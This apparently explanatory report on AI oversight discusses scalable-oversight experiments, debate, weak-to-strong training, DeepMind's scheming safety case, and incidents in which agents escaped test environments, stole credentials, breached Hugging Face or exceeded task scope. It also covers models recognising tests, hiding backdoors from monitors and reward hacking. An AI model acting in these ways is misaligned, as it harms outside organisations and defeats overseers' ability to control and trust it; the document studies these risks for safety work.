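Engels and colleagues rated models' general ability separately from their skill at particular games, because the two can differ. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. They then played models against each other in four games and fitted curves for how skill at overseeing, and at defeating oversight, rises with general ability. The last column of this table comes from extrapolating those curves.

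| Game | The overseer's task | As models become more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must work out which player is secretly eliminating them | Detection improves faster than deception | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | Judging improves, while debaters get no better at defeating the judge | 51.7% |
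| Backdoor Code | A monitor must spot a hidden flaw in a program | Attackers improve much faster than monitors | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Monitoring improves, while skill at escaping hardly changes | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so debate helps the judge very little at this gap. The other three rates are low even though overseers improve faster than their opponents in two of those games. Faster improvement helps only if the overseer becomes more capable, and here the overseer is 400 points behind its opponent. In Wargames, the gap lowers the success rate mainly because the monitor is weak, not because the escaping AI is strong, so a developer in that position would benefit from using the best monitor available.

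In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to write a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no more likely to go unnoticed. This makes the result a little less worrying than it looks.

The success rates assume that the overseer may proceed in steps. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Steps help overseers who already have an advantage. Suppose that a game gives the overseer a 600-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. If the opponent is 400 points stronger in general ability, the overseer still has a 200-point advantage and succeeds about 76% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer has a 400-point advantage in each, and both steps succeed about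 83% of the time. But in a game that gives the overseer no advantage, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time, while four steps of 100 points all succeed less than 2% of the time.

Nesting also assumes that a model that passes one step can be trusted to oversee the next. If the first overseer misses a deceptive model, that model then oversees everything above it. The calculation counts this as a failure, but developers might not know it had happened.

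These estimates date from early 2025 and are based on models far weaker than those of December 2026. Engels and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They told models to play the villain, so the games don't show how often a model would choose that role. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. So the success rates are poor forecasts for any real system. The more useful finding is that the effect of a capability gap varies greatly with the task.

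### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. They hoped that lying would be harder when an equally capable opponent could point out the lie. Debate is related to interactive proofs, but the judge checks arguments in ordinary language instead of polynomials, so a dishonest debater may win with an argument whose flaw the judge can't find.

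The early experiments gave some grounds for optimism. Khan and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. People who read a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who answered without help. But these judges, like the regulators in the Volkswagen case, lacked information more than intelligence, so a debater could help by quoting the right passage. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges the same information as the debaters, the judges did not consistently do better with a debate than alone.

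*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain the mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see both the problem and the solution. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

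Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings of models. With the researchers' main prompt, the judges in these pairings scored 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They improved mostly by endorsing fewer wrong answers. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairings.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims. For example, a critic might give an input on which the proposed program fails, and a weak judge can work through that case without being able to write the program. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to rely on. The nurses who did primed checks may have made a similar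 mistake. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

They also found that the rebuttals added no measurable benefit. One independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation, so developers may not need a full debate.

The best recent evidence about human judges is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In five experiments, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few non-experts know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not improve.

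The improvement is encouraging, but accuracy was still low. With only about 100 people per experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change was far from statistically significant.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. These judges started out much better informed than the people, so debate had less to correct. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an AI can replace a human judge in a procedure that worked for people.

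A less adversarial format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step towards an answer they both accepted. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, but stronger judges did 2.8% to 3.7% worse. The comparison used only one pair of advisers. The format is also risky because two dishonest advisers could agree on the same wrong answer.

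Developers can also use debate in training by rewarding the side the judge prefers. Carro and colleagues describe two other experiments from 2026. In one, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted. None of this shows how debate would perform in a company's daily work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

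### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Researchers have also tested whether a strong model can learn the right behavior from a supervisor that often makes mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. The researchers called this *weak-to-strong generalization*.

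They measured how much of the gap between the supervisor's score and the student's score with perfect training the student recovered. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student scores 75% but would score 90% with perfect training, the student has recovered half of the gap. The student can outperform its supervisor because it already has much of the ability it needs, and the supervisor's labels only have to point it towards the right task. But the method worked much less well on the models that developers use to score an assistant's answers, a case that matters more for safety.

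*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation of the effect, in which weak supervision draws out knowledge that the strong model already has. It leaves the deeper kinds of network that language models use for future work. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes that the weak supervisor criticise answers instead of labelling them right or wrong. A person who can't design a bridge may still notice that a design has no way for lorries to get onto it. As in the debates, the weak party does better when it only has to find a fault.

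Weak-to-strong training aims to improve the model's disposition, so it is not a check in the sense used here. It also gives little reassurance about deception, because GPT-4 showed no sign of trying to resist its training. A weak supervisor would find it much harder to train a model that hid its abilities or goals.

### When AI checkers make the same mistakes

Using several AI reviewers helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), examined more than 350 models and found that the models often make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

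This limits what an overseer can learn by comparing two models' answers. Take 1,000 four-option questions that both models get wrong. If they chose among the three wrong options at random, they would agree on about 333. At the rate Kim and colleagues found, they would agree on 600, and an overseer who trusted matching answers would accept all 600. (Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more than a third of the time.)

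Models from the same company or with the same architecture made especially similar mistakes. But Kim and colleagues found that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them on different architectures, so buying the reviewer from a competitor may not solve the problem.

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers' measure of similarity excludes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. In weak-to-strong training, the student gained more when it and its supervisor knew different things.

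Both studies used 2025 models and mostly multiple-choice questions, so the exact rates may not apply to current models doing real work. They also measured honest mistakes, not collusion. Still, they suggest that Drexler's proposal to have AI systems check each other could be harder to carry out, since it relies on differences between the systems that may be shrinking.

Carro and colleagues' experiments with groups of judges support the same conclusion. When people voted after a debate, with more confident people's votes counting for more, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No way of combining AI judges improved accuracy significantly, even with more judges. In groups of copies of one model, outnumbered members switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The reverse was true in groups of different models, which is some reason to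 mix models even if their mistakes overlap.

### Tasks on which a check can survive a capability gap

Lean can check a proof by a far more capable author, while the monitors in Backdoor Code do badly against an author moderately stronger than they are. An important difference is that Lean rejects any proof with a step it can't verify, so an author gains nothing by being obscure. A monitor accepts any program in which it finds no flaw, so a more capable attacker gains by hiding the flaw better. A developer can sometimes reverse this by accepting only programs that the reviewer can fully follow. The drawback is that the reviewer will also reject good programs, but a model will no longer benefit just because its work is hard to understand.

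Checks are also more reliable when a mistake leaves evidence that a weak overseer can test, such as an input that crashes a program. Finding that evidence may take a critic nearly as capable as the model, but the overseer doesn't have to trust the critic, since a false accusation will fail the test. A bad business strategy rarely leaves evidence like this. Its flaw may lie in a judgment about what customers will want in five years, and the overseer may only be able to judge by which adviser sounds more convincing.

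Extra intelligence also stops mattering in games as simple as noughts and crosses, as Grace pointed out. Engels and colleagues had models play another such game, in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who can leave the count at 1, 6, 11 and 16 always wins, and models that had found this strategy gained nothing from being more intelligent. The graph test is an even clearer case, because nobody can guess a fair coin more than half the time. Persuasion probably has no such limit, or at least nobody has found one.

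A developer can choose these tasks deliberately. Suppose a bank wants an AI to write its payment software but fears a hidden flaw. It could ask a weaker model to check the code for anything suspicious, but this check becomes less reliable as the capability gap between the two models widens. Or it could require the AI to supply a formal proof that the software never releases a payment without two valid approvals, and have a proof checker verify it. A much more capable AI would find the proof checker no easier to fool, as long as the checker had no bugs it could exploit. But the AI could still persuade two employees to approve a fraudulent payment without making the proof invalid.

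## AI safeguards in 2026, on the record and in company policy

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a *safety case* for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, DeepMind compared the model with trusted people, relying on its own view of what ordinary oversight had achieved with employees.

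### DeepMind's comparison with its employees

DeepMind wanted to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do.
2. A model under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the best people.
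3. The model would also need basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and of the setting it works in.
4. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
5. So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The argument is attractive mainly because it requires no assumptions about the model's disposition, which is much harder to establish. But it then depends heavily on how well oversight works on people.

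Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each worked on it about one day a week for three months, and they found three of its premises unsupported. DeepMind had described its evidence about human oversight as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. They called this an intuitive analogy. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus, but its sources supported only the weaker point that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The reviewers also rejected the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, and gave two counter-examples.

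On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In both cases someone with privileged access made a bad change without needing to hide anything, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

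The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. Barrett and colleagues set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about deliberate harm, so DeepMind could narrow its claim to say that oversight stops most sabotage. That claim would need evidence too, because a saboteur could presumably make the same kind of change as a careless engineer and call it a mistake afterwards.

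The reviewers also thought that AI systems differ from employees in ways that matter for oversight. AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, may produce more work than people can review, and are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time. DeepMind had already conceded some of this, including that a model might act too fast for its overseers or have more opportunities than a person to do harm. Barrett and colleagues add that many copies of a model, each with limited permissions, might together have nearly the access of a network administrator. Companies mostly design their oversight of employees to catch one bad insider at a time.

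The review was deliberately adversarial and judged the case by the standards for a decision to deploy a model, though it was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case for such a decision or had meant it as research. Barrett and colleagues say the gaps reflect the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind.

One of the reviewers' scenarios came close to predicting the Hugging Face breach. In their review, dated 27 April 2026, they described an agent in a badly isolated test environment that obtains real credentials and establishes itself outside the company's oversight. They rated this as moderately plausible and thought it would not require stealth. They also warned that staff who noticed something odd might delay a shutdown because they were unsure whether the incident was real. Ten days after the review's date, OpenAI began the training run that led to the breach.

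### What OpenAI noticed, and when

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds details from the company's technical report. Together, they show that people had several chances to stop the agents.

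| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet from an environment meant to be isolated | The work continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4 July | The agents' activity overloaded an internal service, which failed | OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials and fixed the flaw the agents had used |
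| Later in July | Hugging Face revoked credentials that the agents had used against it | OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the same credentials |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees were unaware of the intrusion for several days. By then, a faster response could have limited only further damage.

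OpenAI's monitoring did not lead anyone to stop the agents in time, even though a team and a tool had both detected something wrong before the breach. Similarly, the SEC received a letter showing that Madoff's account was empty and did not follow up. Both failures could have happened even if the overseers were at least as intelligent as the party they were checking.

The agents were also capable enough to find a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. They read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including the credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert. If an intruder can reach both a system and the tool that monitors it, the company has fewer independent layers of defense than it thinks. In its technical report, OpenAI similarly calls for security controls that are independent of one another.

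OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do. It says the guardrails in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but OpenAI's staff had already received two warnings and let the work continue, so the guardrails would have helped only if someone had acted on their alert or if they had stopped the agents automatically.

### Was it the model or the company?

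The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI identified three conditions that combined in the incident: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Safeguards mostly act on the environment. The panel was more concerned about the agents' disposition, warning that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

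Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of alignment. They worry that this makes corporate misconduct look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from legal liability, a well-tested remedy. People decided to continue after the June alert, which supports this objection.

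The two explanations are compatible, however. Constantin reports OpenAI's finding that its training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A company can therefore be responsible both for missing safeguards and for training a model to look for weaknesses. A penalty would give the company a reason to fix both, but it would come too late if the harm were catastrophic.

The panel also pointed out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity manage high-risk systems with incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. But it doubted that these practices would be enough for more capable agents, and it wanted assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. The panel thus treated older checks as a starting point, and the analogy with human precedents can't support much more than that.

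### What Anthropic found when it looked

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company first used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it noticed a set that the scan had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

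Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or roughly 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring only to the extent that Claude can recognise misconduct by Claude. If the reviewer shared a blind spot with the model it reviewed, searching more transcripts would not remove it.

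All four incidents resulted from one mistake, an accidental internet connection in tests that were supposed to run without one. The same outside partner had built the tests. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that it builds into its released models, as is standard in such tests.

In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. The 21% rate is high, but it comes from a hacking exercise with safeguards off and can't be used to predict how often Claude misbehaves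 in an ordinary office.

Ordinary tasks caused problems too. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites or got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies, and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring.

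### Models that recognise a test

The incidents came mostly from tests, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software for recognising emissions tests showed how badly this can mislead a regulator. Models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

The clearest published measurements come from the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, in which Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. In a random pair with one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. A simple human baseline scored 92%, and guessing would score 50%. DeepMind judged that the same model lacked the situational awareness it needed to cause severe harm. DeepMind tested whether the model could use such knowledge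 to remove its own constraints, so the two results are consistent. But they support Barrett and colleagues' view that DeepMind's tests were only weak evidence for a general lack of situational awareness.

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years writes that they believe the problem has since become critical. The researcher argues that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. As a result, the researcher argues, models will increasingly seem aligned whether or not they are, and future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human constraints.

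The tests could understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can recognise them. For example, a model might recognise nine tests in ten and never misbehave in those, but misbehave in 2% of the tasks it does not recognise as tests. It would then misbehave about 20 times in 10,000 tests and about 200 times in 10,000 real tasks, ten times as many. If the model got better at recognising tests, its score would improve while its conduct in real tasks stayed the same.

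Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access. A model that believed this might attack a real company the way it would attack a pretend one. The model would still be dangerous, but we would learn less from the attack about what it would do if it knew the company was real.

The claim that future experiments will show almost nothing is probably too strong. Developers can study records of ordinary work as well as staged tests, and Anthropic's October cases included both. But a model may suspect that someone is watching its ordinary work too. If it behaves well for that reason, a developer who removed the monitoring because of the clean record would be removing the cause of the good behaviour. Evaluation awareness is therefore one of the better reasons to keep safeguards on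 a model that seems trustworthy, even though it makes it harder to tell how much those safeguards achieve.

### What incident reports cannot show

A list of published incidents leaves out the attempts that safeguards stopped. The same three incidents could appear on the list whether monitors blocked 2,997 of 3,000 attempts (99.9%) or three of six (50%). Readers could estimate the detection probability only if developers also published the number of blocked attempts and some estimate of the attempts that nobody noticed.

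Comparing companies by their number of reported incidents is also misleading. Anthropic found its fourth case because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. A regulator who punished the company with the most reports might be punishing the one that searched hardest. Airlines face a similar problem and often promise not to punish pilots who report honest mistakes.

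The company that caused an incident usually controls most of the evidence about it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate report that did quote the models, but their investigation covered only the attack on Hugging Face. Patel (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that it did not examine how agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems, which Patel considers even more concerning. The public account of that later compromise therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

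The most serious incidents occurred in tests run with some safeguards switched off. They show what the models could do and how the test environments failed, but neither side of the debate can use them to calculate how often the safeguards on released products fail.

### How long developers say checks should last

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the character and behaviour it wants Claude to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the "current period" of AI development. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without anyone knowing, including the model itself. It expects to give AI systems more autonomy as trust in them grows.

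This looks more like probation than a permanent check. But the constitution sets no date or test for ending it, so Anthropic could keep the priority for two years or fifty. The priority also mainly concerns the model's disposition. A model that willingly accepts correction makes safeguards easier to operate, but they still have to work if training has failed to produce that willingness.

Microsoft's position is less provisional. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe four constraints in the draft code of conduct that Microsoft's AI division opened for comment on 14 September 2026. The division's models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. None of these constraints has an end date. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of the shutdown rule but note that it leaves open who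 controls the switch and who decides to use it. An obedient model offers little protection if nobody orders it to stop, as happened at OpenAI in June.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. These checks apply to the companies rather than to their models. Anthropic can consistently make Claude's deference provisional and the scrutiny of Anthropic permanent, because improving a company's models doesn't by itself improve its incentives.

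Access alone is a limited check because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything. The experience of Gujarat's auditors suggests that it also matters who chooses and pays evaluators. Still, Anthropic discovered its January incident while preparing transcripts for METR, which suggests that expecting an outside reader can make a company check its own records more carefully.

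Amodei has since added a check that restarts with each new model. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei acknowledged that this is much shorter than the 60 days he had called for. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's work. To fit that into the ten working days of a two-week wait, Anthropic would need about eight people working full time, with everything they needed from the start. The wait may be long enough for automated tests, but it is short for a review of the assumptions behind those tests.

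### The rule for the laboratories' own staff

AI companies also keep checks on employees they trust. In May 2025, Anthropic announced security measures that included two-party authorisation for access to model weights, so one person cannot obtain them alone. OpenAI said in 2024 that it required several people to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights. Both are versions of the two-person rule, which applies to anyone seeking access, whether or not they are under suspicion.

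This is probably the closest human precedent for AI safeguards, because the same companies apply it to the same assets. A company that won't let a senior engineer copy the weights alone would need a good reason to let an AI agent do so. A year of good behavior by the agent would be a poor reason, since the engineer may have behaved well for ten years and still isn't allowed to copy them alone.

The rule also shows that a company can keep a check it does not consider sufficient. When Anthropic adopted its stricter security standard in 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard was meant to withstand. Two-party authorisation still makes theft harder and stops some careless mistakes.

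If a company applies the rule to AI agents and one copy of a model approves another copy's request for access, the second signature may not add an independent judgment. Having a person approve the request avoids this problem, unless that person receives hundreds of requests a day and starts approving them without reading them. The company could reserve human approval for the few actions it can't reverse, such as sending the model's weights outside its network.

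### Limits on the gap itself

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed limiting how far AI may outgrow its overseers, a check that institutions don't usually need for people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This is close to Rost's argument about governance, but it comes from a company that is trying to build such systems.

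If an AI were perfectly aligned, it would never attempt a harmful act, and no safeguard would be load-bearing in the sense used here. Altman and Brockman want people to stay in control partly to preserve human freedom and agency. A more practical argument for their limit is that people who couldn't understand a system would struggle to tell whether it was perfectly aligned or only seemed to be.

Under the proposal, developers should accept evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The burden of proof would fall on whoever wanted to go further, as it does on an airline that wants to fly with one pilot.

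OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since OpenAI says that it paused training of its most capable models in September and that doing so hurt its competitive position, but the criticism will be hard to rebut until somebody proposes a numerical limit.

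OpenAI's suggested measure is *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For example, if a model gives four correct words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods use the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, which would make perplexity a useful measure for companies to share. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores.

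Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and called the underlying measure an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards.

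OpenAI's own data support the point about missing capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov analyzes models that anyone can download and finds that capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over to those models, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

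The Hugging Face breach makes Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning more serious, because OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A cap that moved effort into this kind of training could slow the growth of the capability gap while making models' dispositions worse. Developers may be able to prevent this by improving the rewards, but the risk is a reason not to judge a limit only by how much it slows progress.

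A more basic difficulty is that perplexity measures only the model, while the gap between the model and its overseers also depends on the check. The same model might be unable to fool a proof checker but easily get a backdoor past a human reviewer. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A developer could test that more directly by planting harmful acts in ordinary work and counting how many the monitors catch. Asking a capable model to commit the acts would make the test harder, but if the model recognised the test, it might deliberately get caught.
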